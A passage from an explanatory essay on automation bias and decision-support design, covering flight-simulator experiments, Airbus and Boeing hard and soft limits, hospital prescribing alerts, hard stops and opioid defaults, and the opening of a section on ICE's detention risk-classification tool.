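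| Choosing an action | Software recommends a ruling, referee decides | Specialist decides | Software decides |
| Carrying it out | Referee issues the ruling | Specialist approves the case | Software issues the fine |

Nevada and Michigan can both truthfully say that a person makes the decision, but only Nevada has automated part of the third stage. That difference probably matters, because a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people tend to over-rely more on aids that recommend a specific action than on aids that only support the analysis.

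Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than expected. Critics object that a single scale from manual to automatic treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, although both can increase with a good display.

A low level of automation is not always the safer choice either. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that full automation is often best for rigid tasks that need no flexibility and have a low probability of system failure. Speeding fines are a fair example, but contested dismissals need more flexibility because the referee may have to decide which witness to believe.

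### Trust that matches reliability

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) asked why people rely on a system too much or too little. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences whether the person actually relies on the system but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator may distrust a tool and still follow it because there's no time to do anything else.

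Good design, in their view, should aim for appropriate trust, and more trust isn't always better. They described the match between trust and a system's real abilities in three ways:

- *Calibration* is whether the level of trust fits the system's capability. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust to disuse.
- *Resolution* is whether trust changes when capability changes. The Los Angeles caseworkers who followed about 70% of a chatbot's suggestions, however accurate it was, had very poor resolution.
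- *Specificity* is whether the person trusts particular functions separately, or the system as a whole.

The 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 shows why trust in automation needs to be specific. The pilots were relying on the auto-throttle to maintain speed as they approached San Francisco, but they hadn't realised that their own settings had stopped it from doing so. As Ong and colleagues recount, the aircraft became too slow to keep flying. Trusting the auto-throttle was reasonable in general, but not in the mode the pilots had selected.

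A pilot can judge how much to trust an autopilot by comparing it with the instruments on every flight. Judging an automated system is harder for a benefits specialist, who may never learn which approved cases were wrong.

### The flight-simulator experiments

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) gave 80 students a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right, while the aid was very reliable but could make mistakes.

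The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. In six others it gave no prompt when the student should have acted, and missing such an event is an *error of omission*. In the remaining six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map. Following that instruction is an *error of commission*.

Skitka reports in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student with the aid followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

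Participants evidently relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and those without it averaged 83.68. The published paper's abstract emphasises that people without the aid did better, which was true only of the events the aid got wrong. Students with the aid made about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. They would have been better off without it if each extra error where it failed did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each error it prevented.

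A second experiment in the NASA report, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member had no significant effect on either kind of error. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, or telling students in training that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error in training helped somewhat. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but it didn't reduce omissions. These results are discouraging for agencies that rely on a reminder or a second signature, though a colleague who reviews the file separately before countersigning might do better than the second crew members in this experiment, who were busy with arithmetic problems.

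Pilots made similar mistakes, though they have more reason to be careful than students earning course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. They said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. In an earlier study, 75% of crews shut down an engine when an automatic checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25% of crews using a paper checklist.

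### What researchers have found since

The early experiments couldn't easily show whether people failed to look at the contrary evidence or looked and disbelieved it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the failure to look *weak* automation bias and the disbelief *strong* automation bias. A screen that makes the operator open the file may prevent the weak form, but it does little for an operator who reads the file and still trusts the computer over it. They also argue that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, and that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count.

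A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as reading scans for signs of cancer. Many researchers had thought it came mainly from juggling several tasks, as pilots do. On their account, the bias depends on how hard the automation is to check, and people are more likely to accept an output when checking it takes a lot of mental effort. Experience gives only partial protection. A 2023 study found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them.

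*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and 2025. Romeo and Conti found that explaining an AI's output often makes users more accepting of the system without making their decisions more accurate. Technical explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. People followed fewer wrong recommendations when they worked harder to verify them. Romeo and Conti therefore favour designs that get users to check for themselves, and experimenters have since tested several versions of cognitive forcing with this aim.

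Their review can't show how common over-reliance is compared with under-reliance, because they selected studies about over-reliance. Separate research on *algorithm aversion* has found that some people reject a computer's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the computer outperforms them.

Language models add some difficulties. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that their answers can be partly right, which makes it harder to say whether someone relied on them correctly, and that they can state errors as fluently and confidently as facts. Ong and colleagues compare them with automatic landing systems, which have certified limits on crosswind and other conditions. A pilot knows not to use the system outside those limits, but a caseworker with a chatbot usually has no comparable limits to go by.

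People and AI can also work well together. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomised 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. The software chose which scans needed a second reader, so the radiologists had a manageable job and stayed in practice.

### Interlocks and the order of safety measures

Safety engineers have long assumed that people will sometimes fail to notice things, so they prefer to remove a hazard altogether. If they can't, they put a barrier between the hazard and people, and they rely on warnings and training only for the danger that remains. A warning works only if someone notices and acts on it every time. The failure of the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment is a small example of this weakness.

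The cognitive scientist Donald Norman popularised the term *forcing function* in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988). It is a constraint that stops a person from continuing until they have completed the previous step properly. A common type is the *interlock*, which makes operations happen in the right order. For example, a microwave oven switches off when somebody opens the door. The hard stop is the equivalent in decision software.

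Forcing functions work best when the blocked action is almost never right and the block causes little trouble. A microwave that won't run with its door open meets both conditions. Wearing a seat belt is also nearly always sensible, but forcing people to do it caused more trouble. For the 1974 model year, US regulators in effect required new cars not to start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. A bag of shopping on the passenger seat could prevent the car from starting, and many drivers disconnected the device. Congress banned the requirement in 1974.

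Bainbridge wrote that, unless the steps must follow a fixed sequence, designers should base such checks on the effect of an action and not on the operator's method, because people may have good reasons for using different methods. For the 30-tablet limit discussed earlier, this would mean adding up all of a patient's orders while letting the doctor fill in the prescription in whatever sequence suited the consultation.

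Some human-factors writers think the whole approach treats people too much as a source of error. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in what people do is an indispensable asset, and that few of the field's common solutions would work without it. For example, Colorado's eligibility workers kept benefits going by entering fictitious data to get around incorrect rules. A stricter interlock would have stopped them, but it would also have stopped anyone who entered false data for a worse reason, so the designer has to judge which danger is greater.

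### Limits that pilots can and can't exceed

The two largest aircraft makers made this choice differently, with Airbus choosing a hard stop and Boeing a soft one. On Airbus jets since the A320, which entered service in 1988, software normally prevents pilots from exceeding certain limits. For instance, the aircraft won't bank beyond 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. Pilots can remove the limits by switching off some of the computers. On Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, the control wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank further.

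A hard limit lets a pilot react instantly without having to judge how far the aircraft can safely be pushed. When an Airbus lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain could pull the stick fully back without risk of stalling before landing on the Hudson River. But a hard limit can be dangerous when the software acts on false information. In 2008, faulty sensor data led the computers of a Qantas Airbus to push its nose down in level flight, injuring more than 100 people.

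Pilots may also come to depend on a protection that disappears when they need it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus flying over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the software stopped protecting against stalls. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

A soft limit lets pilots exceed it in an emergency that designers didn't foresee. Defenders of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at roughly five times the force of gravity, well above the 2.5 that Airbus software would allow, and landed the damaged aircraft safely. However, hard limits might have kept the aircraft from rolling into the dive. A confused pilot can also override a soft limit as easily as a skilled one. Airbus and Boeing aircraft are now so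 safe that accident records don't clearly favour either approach.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human-factors standard, tells designers to keep the user in command. It advises against automation that can veto users' actions with no means of override, unless there isn't enough time for the user to decide. That exception fits an aircraft stall much better than an unemployment appeal, where a referee has hours or days. An agency that wants a block the referee can't override therefore needs some other justification, and it can usually provide a supervisor who can lift the block.

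### When it is reasonable to defer

The earlier 100-case example showed that an operator's overrides can lower accuracy, and this happens more easily the better the tool is. Suppose a tool is right in 495 of 500 cases. A reviewer catches 3 of its 5 errors but also wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs, or about 10. Together, the reviewer and the tool get 488 cases right (495 − 10 + 3), so accuracy falls from 99% to about 97.6%.

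The same reviewer would improve a worse tool:

| Tool's accuracy | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 of 5 | about 10 of 495 | 97.6% |
| 97% | 9 of 15 | about 10 of 485 | 96.9% |
| 90% | 30 of 50 | 9 of 450 | 94.2% |

If all errors matter equally, this reviewer does more harm than good when the tool's accuracy is above about 96.8%. When the reviewer disagrees with the 99% accurate tool, the tool is right more than three times out of four. This example illustrates Bainbridge's impossible task and shows that deferring to a very reliable tool can be reasonable.

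A reviewer can defer to the software and still read each file, overriding only on strong evidence, such as a payslip that the software never received. That should cut wrong overrides far more than correct ones. With the 99% tool, wrong overrides would have to fall from about 10 to 3 for the reviewer to break even.

The review is worth having even at 97.6% if each error the reviewer catches would have done more than about 3.3 times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces. A tool's accuracy can also drop when the law or the applicant pool changes. An agency that removes its reviewers because the tool was right 99% of the time last year needs another way to detect such a drop.

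### The moral crumple zone

An operator who can seldom improve on a tool may still be kept in place to be held responsible when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who has little real control over a system but, in her words as quoted by Dovetail, "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

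Elish's examples include Air France 447, where the automation had done most of the flying and then handed over to the pilots within seconds, with unreliable speed readings. Bainbridge had warned about this situation 26 years earlier. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, which makes him easy to blame.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show that a formal power to override automation may be of little use in practice. Software acting on data from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots could cut power to the system that moved the tail, and Boeing initially stressed that existing procedures covered the problem, but it hadn't described the software in the pilots' manuals before the first crash. In the second crash, the crew cut the power but couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

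Operators can also be at fault. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Investigators also found that the software never recognised the victim as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver's carelessness doesn't excuse Uber, which had given one person a long, uneventful watch, a task people are known to do badly.

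Whether it is fair to blame an operator therefore depends on whether they had the time to check, access to the contrary evidence and the authority to act on it. A Nevada referee formally has full authority. But if managers expected a ruling every fifteen minutes, a referee who missed an error in a long file would still have signed the decision, and the agency could say that a person had reviewed it.

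## Hospital prescribing: reminders, warnings, blocks and defaults

Aircraft accidents are too rare to show whether hard or soft limits work better, but hospitals handle enough prescriptions to allow a comparison. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software usually checks the order against a set of rules and may respond to a breach with a reminder, a soft stop or a hard stop. It may also fill in a default quantity.

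### One hospital, three strengths of constraint

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai combines reminders, warnings and blocks in one system. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that the system flagged in 2024, out of about 2.6 million. The system flags a prescription as "irrational" if, for example, the dose is too high or the drug doesn't suit the diagnosis. Its rules come from package inserts, clinical guidelines, expert statements and past prescriptions.

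The check runs as soon as the doctor submits a prescription. If the prescription passes, it goes on to pricing and dispensing. If it breaks a rule, the next step depends on the level that the hospital has given that rule:

- At the reminder level, the doctor sees a notice and can issue the prescription unchanged.
- At the warning level, the doctor must revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it.
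- At the mandatory level, the doctor must revise the prescription, or the software won't issue it.

The warning level has an extra step if a pharmacist is online. The software sends the pharmacist the prescription and the doctor's reason, and the pharmacist approves or refuses the prescription. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the software issues the prescription. After a refusal, the doctor can revise the prescription, or give a reason for rejecting the pharmacist's decision and issue the prescription anyway. This is a soft stop, even with a pharmacist involved, because the doctor makes the final decision.

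Under the 30-second rule, the doctor's prescription goes through by default if the pharmacist doesn't respond in time. This prevents a busy pharmacist from holding up a patient's medicine, but it also lets some prescriptions through without a pharmacist's review. Of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist, 295 (about 21%) timed out. The step also matters less than it might appear from the workflow, because only 1.12% of all flagged prescriptions went to a pharmacist.

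| Level | Flagged | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.91% |

"Stopped" means the hospital didn't issue the flagged prescription, though the doctor may have issued a corrected one. The hospital still issued 106 flagged prescriptions at the mandatory level, its strictest setting.

The design probably explains much of these very large differences, but the hospital didn't assign the levels at random. It put most dose and quantity errors at the warning level, and moved drugs that didn't match the diagnosis down to reminders. Doctors who enter the wrong dose by accident will probably correct it when told, while those who prescribe a drug for an unlisted use may well have meant to, and would be harder to dissuade at any level. The differences in the table therefore reflect both the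 constraint and the type of error.

One nasal spray, mometasone, also strongly affected the results. Children aged 3 to 11 should get one spray in each nostril, but the ordering software filled in the adult dose of 2, meaning two sprays per nostril. The checking software read the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which is the correct dose for children, so it did not flag the overdose. It flagged only two to four of these prescriptions a month until pharmacists noticed the mismatch and changed the rule in April 2024, and then flagged 3,022 in May.

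Doctors dropped or corrected 15,113 of the year's flagged spray prescriptions, 37% of all the prescriptions the system stopped. If all the spray flags were warnings, as most flags for dosage errors were, then warnings stopped only about 43% of the other prescriptions they flagged. Much of the system's apparent success therefore came from catching an error that a default in the hospital's own software had encouraged.

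Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether patients were better off, and they had no independent standard for deciding which flags were right. They report that the share of rational prescriptions rose from 95.23% to 96.79% once stopped prescriptions were excluded. But this share only measures agreement with the software's rules, and before April the hospital presumably counted a couple of thousand overdoses a month as rational.

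Doctors gave a written reason for 25,844 flagged prescriptions. The hospital stopped 3.06% of these, compared with 40.87% of those without a reason. This difference doesn't show that the reasons were good, because at the warning level a doctor gets a prescription through by writing a reason. The 3.06% figure would be low even if the reasons were worthless, and at least 94% of them were never seen by a pharmacist.

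When pharmacists made a decision, they approved 868 of 1,089 prescriptions, or about 80%. This may be because doctors who insist on a prescription usually have good reasons, or because pharmacists with 30 seconds to decide don't often object. Pharmacists disapproved of 220 prescriptions. Doctors rejected 60 of those decisions, and the hospital issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions.

### A block that worked and had to stop

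Researchers have to test different designs on the same error to separate the effect of the design from that of the error type. A trial in Philadelphia did this for the prescribing of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial, quotes lead researcher Brian Strom as calling this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

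*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) describes the trial, which randomised 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals. One group got a new alert when they tried to combine the drugs. In the control group, pharmacists telephoned prescribers about the combination, as usual.

The new alert was a message to the clinician that the system couldn't process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past it only by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, an infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by leaving the ordering system and telephoning the pharmacy. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because they had left a way through but deliberately made it inconvenient.

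A response counted as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the new design and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. Few design changes in this field have had such a large effect on behaviour in a randomised trial.

However, the alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, two of whom got the antibiotic late and two warfarin. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm, although Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm". The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

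The trial's main measure counted a doctor's giving up on the order as the desired response even when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, so it couldn't have revealed the delays. The researchers learned of them only because the board had required them to monitor patients for harm. A hospital that installed the same alert and tracked only how often doctors obeyed it would have seen a fourfold improvement.

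Requiring doctors to respond to an alert doesn't seem to be enough to change their prescribing. The same team ran another trial, with 1,963 clinicians, on warfarin and common anti-inflammatory painkillers, another combination that can cause bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that required a response with a commercial one that only displayed information. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two trials involved different drugs, so they don't isolate the effect of the block exactly, but they suggest that the inconvenience of phoning the pharmacy affected prescribing more than the interruption did.

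### What the wider evidence adds

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. Most of the studies found improvements, but few compared a hard stop with a soft one. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports four such comparisons, and the hard stop did better in three. In the fourth, where doctors had to renew orders for physically restraining patients, both types of alert helped and neither did better.

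None of the four studies compared how often patients were harmed under the two designs. The evidence for hard stops is therefore mainly that they change what clinicians order. One comparison found that hard stops saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. Blocks suit this purpose because a patient rarely loses much when a hospital doesn't repeat a recent test.

Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that clinicians disliked the hard stops. The review also found workarounds. One hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, but they recorded it no more often than before, and some avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. A third hospital made doctors complete a pain assessment, and many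 took the fastest route through it even when this produced contradictory records.

A false entry in a medical record is harder to judge than the fictitious data in Colorado's benefits system, because it may get the patient the right treatment but mislead the next doctor who reads the file.

Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals had involved them in the design, revised it several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study linked less frequent hard stops to greater acceptance. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute care setting* (2023), a medication-safety bulletin, recommends that doctors and pharmacists help choose which orders to block, so that staff have less reason to work around the blocks.

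Studies of alerts in general have a similar gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that prescribing improved in 58. Only about one in six measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies fell short of the reviewers' quality criteria.

### Alert fatigue

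Many warnings are wrong or irrelevant, and alert fatigue leads doctors to dismiss the few that matter along with the rest. Hospitals therefore cannot replace all blocks with warnings.

In an extreme case, clinicians at a large teaching hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, overrode 98.9% of drug-allergy alerts in 2023. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 of these alerts, about 11 for each patient who had any.

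Most of these overrides were probably reasonable. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital may be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

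The override rate barely varied, which suggests fatigue. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of other alerts. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. If clinicians had been weighing each alert, a patient's earlier treatment should have made a much bigger difference.

The software prompted for a reason each time, but this didn't help much. The most common answer, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors told the researchers informally that they could often predict false alerts and would pick a meaningless reason, such as the preselected one.

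Doctors heed some kinds of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had previously been prescribed one of these painkillers, and about 4% otherwise. Clinicians seemed to take the patient's history into account here, which makes the behavior behind the Birmingham figures look more like habit.

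Removing bad alerts is an obvious remedy. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that asked its doctors which alerts they found most troublesome. Their top answer was a notice that pharmacists would no longer check prescriptions that day, followed by a warning that prescribing seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's reimbursement. The hospital then removed two types of alert that it considered unimportant for safety.

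A high override rate doesn't prove that an alert is useless. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure that appeared as soon as doctors opened the patient's chart. The paper calls it a hard stop, but it was really a soft stop, because doctors could dismiss it by choosing a reason. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%, and one used the comment box to demand, in capitals, that the hospital eliminate it.

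Yet this alert worked in the randomised trial that tested it. Doctors who saw it took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in the control group, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Many doctors apparently dismissed the alert, which counted as a failure in the override rate, but then talked to the patient and ordered the treatment themselves.

### When a block is better than a warning

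A hospital choosing between a warning and a block for a given rule can compare the expected harm from each. Of the flagged orders, a share q is harmful and the remaining 1 − q is justified. A warning stops a share a of the harmful orders and a share b of the justified ones. H is the harm done by a harmful order that goes through, and D is the harm done by blocking a justified one.

With a warning, the average cost per flagged order is q(1 − a)H + (1 − q)bD. The first part comes from harmful orders that doctors push through, and the second from justified orders that the warning talks them out of. A block that stops everything costs (1 − q)D, because it lets no harm through but stops every justified order. The block is therefore better when

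q(1 − a)H > (1 − q)(1 − b)D

Suppose that 90% of flagged orders are harmful and the rest are justified, and that a warning stops half of the harmful orders and a fifth of the justified ones. Letting a harmful order through does H = 10 units of harm, and stopping a justified one does D units. For every 100 flagged orders, changing the warning to a block stops another 45 harmful orders, which prevents 450 units of harm. It also stops another 8 justified orders, which does 8 × D units of harm. The block is better as long as D is below about 56, so it can be better even if stopping a justified order does more than five times as much harm as letting a harmful one through.

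The result depends heavily on how accurate the flags are:

| Share of flagged orders that are harmful (q) | Block is better if D is below |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 56 |
| 50% | about 6 |
| 10% | about 0.7 |

*(a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and H = 10 throughout)*

It would therefore be a mistake to turn a warning into a block simply because doctors ignore it. If they dismiss warnings on harmful and justified orders at the same rate, a equals b and the condition becomes D < H × q/(1 − q). In Birmingham, if Masud and colleagues are right that the hospital could safely suppress more than half of its allergy alerts, q is below one half. A block would then make sense only if stopping a justified order did less harm than letting a harmful one through. That is hard to believe of a block on every flagged opioid when the patient is in severe pain and has taken the same drug safely for years.

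Real blocks also leak. If a block stops a share a′ of the harmful orders and b′ of the justified ones, it is better than a warning when

q(a′ − a)H > (1 − q)(b′ − b)D

With the nearly hard stop, clinicians in Philadelphia dropped 111 of the 194 orders, compared with about 26 at the control group's rate. The difference of about 85 includes the 4 known delays, if the measure counted them. If the other 81 orders would all have been harmful, the block did more good than harm unless the average delay was more than about 20 times as harmful as the average unsafe combination. But some of the 81 were probably justified too, since Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason such as having HIV.

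The formula treats D as an average, which can hide a few very serious cases. Most patients can wait a few hours for an antibiotic, but someone with a severe infection may not be able to. A hospital can reduce D by making exceptions quick to obtain. After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals had a pharmacist call the prescriber about the combination. Shanghai's 30-second rule reduces delay even more, but it does so by letting harmful orders through whenever the pharmacist is busy.

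In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example of a good use was an alert when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In such a case q is close to 1 and the patient loses little by not getting the drug. Forcing functions in engineering suit the same conditions.

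To apply the formula, a hospital first has to estimate q by reviewing a sample of flagged orders, including the ones that doctors dropped.

### Defaults

Defaults can cause mistakes even though they don't interrupt the doctor, as with Shanghai's nasal spray. The kidney alert came with orders already ticked, and Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed one of these orders by accident. One patient discovered the mistake by noticing an unfamiliar drug in a visit summary.

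The best-studied defaults in prescribing concern opioid painkillers. Surgeons often prescribed more pills than patients needed, and larger prescriptions make long-term use more likely. In May 2017, a health system with seven hospitals in Connecticut lowered its default opioid prescription after surgery from 30 pills to 12. Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024), in *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, followed 191,379 operations from that change until the end of 2021.

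Over that period, the average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets to 21. The share of patients who got a refill within 90 days stayed between 18.3% and 19.9%, which suggests surgeons weren't leaving many more patients with too little medication. Surgeons also continued to adjust the amount to the patient. In 2021 they exceeded the default for 60.6% of patients who already had an opioid prescription, compared with 36.9% of the others. A hard limit of 12 would have made those adjustments much more difficult.

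It is less clear how much of the fall the default caused. The data begin in the month of the change, so the figure of 32 tablets mostly describes prescribing under the new default. The study also had no comparison group, and the number of opioid prescriptions across Connecticut fell by 20% over the same years. An earlier study of the first three months found an immediate drop, but the default stayed at 12 throughout, so the later decline needs some further explanation.

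The share of prescriptions below the default almost doubled, from 17.8% to 34.6%. A default of 12 may well encourage a surgeon to prescribe 12 tablets instead of 30, but it gives no obvious reason to prescribe 8. Growing concern about opioids probably explains part of this increase. Refills are also an imperfect measure of pain, since some patients put up with it or use other drugs, and the researchers didn't ask them about it.

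A hospital can also remove the default so that the doctor has to choose a number. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, studied a Memphis emergency department that removed the 20-tablet default for its most common opioid in March 2018. The average prescription fell from 18.16 tablets in the four months before the change to 15.35 in the four months after, and the median fell from 20 to 12.

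The effect differed between groups. Emergency doctors and senior surgeons prescribed about five fewer tablets each time, but surgical residents, the group that wrote the most prescriptions, hardly changed. Twenty tablets may have suited the residents' patients, or the residents may have kept typing 20 out of habit. Lord and colleagues favour habit, because the senior surgeons treated similar patients and did cut back.

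This study has a genuine "before" period but still no control group. National and state attention to opioids was increasing at the time, and new legislation limited the study's length. A general trend should have affected the surgical residents too, so their lack of change is some evidence that the missing default affected the others, but it is weak evidence because supervisors might have talked to some groups more than others. The study also didn't record patients' pain, so it can't show whether 15 tablets was better than 18.

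A randomised trial in New York shows that a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned half of 36 clinics and emergency departments to a default of 10 tablets. The other half kept their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank field.

At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%, or by about 16 percentage points. At the other sites, where the default stayed the same, it rose from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjusting for differences between the sites and their patients, the researchers estimated that the new default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points. Without a control group, they might have attributed the whole 16-point rise to the default.

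They also estimate that the new default reduced the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. This estimate is less certain because it depends on the statistical adjustment. The unadjusted average fell by about 7 tablets at the sites with the new default and by about 10 at the others, which had started higher.

The same pattern may affect the research on alerts. In the review by Bell and colleagues, 50 of 56 non-randomised studies found that alerts improved prescribing, compared with 8 of 13 randomised trials. Different alerts and settings could explain some of this gap, but improvements that were already under way would also have looked like effects of the alerts in the non-randomised studies.

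Overall, patients at the New York sites with the lower default didn't return for more opioids or visit emergency departments significantly more often. But among patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids, such as oxycodone, the lower default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points, relative to its effect on patients prescribed weaker opioids. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so the result could be due to chance. If the effect is real, 10 tablets was too few for some patients in serious pain, even though their doctors could have typed a higher number.

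## US immigration detention and disability claims: policy changed through software

A hospital that lowers a default prescription to reduce prescribing has no reason to hide its aim. Government agencies can also change decisions by changing software, but US law often requires them to consult the public before they change a rule. In the federal systems for immigration detention and disability claims, it can be hard to tell whether a software setting counts as a rule.

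### How the detention tool works

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government tries to deport them. The law requires it to detain some of them, including people with certain convictions, and gives it discretion over the rest. Since 2012 officers have used a decision tool called the Risk Classification Assessment. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed its workings from more than 1,700 pages of rules, training material and memos, which they got by suing the government.

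An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether the immigration charges make detention mandatory, and calculates two scores. The public-safety score comes mostly from criminal records. The flight-risk score comes mostly from an interview, and adds points for things like having no stable address and subtracts them for things like living with close family. The software converts each score into a low, medium or high risk, and the combination leads to one of four outputs:

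- release under supervision
- detain, but allow release on bond, a payment that people lose if they abscond
- detain without bond
- "supervisor to determine", which is no recommendation at all.

The first version also suggested a bond amount of $1,000 per point. Someone with 12 public-safety points and a flight-risk score of −2 would get a suggested bond of $10,000.

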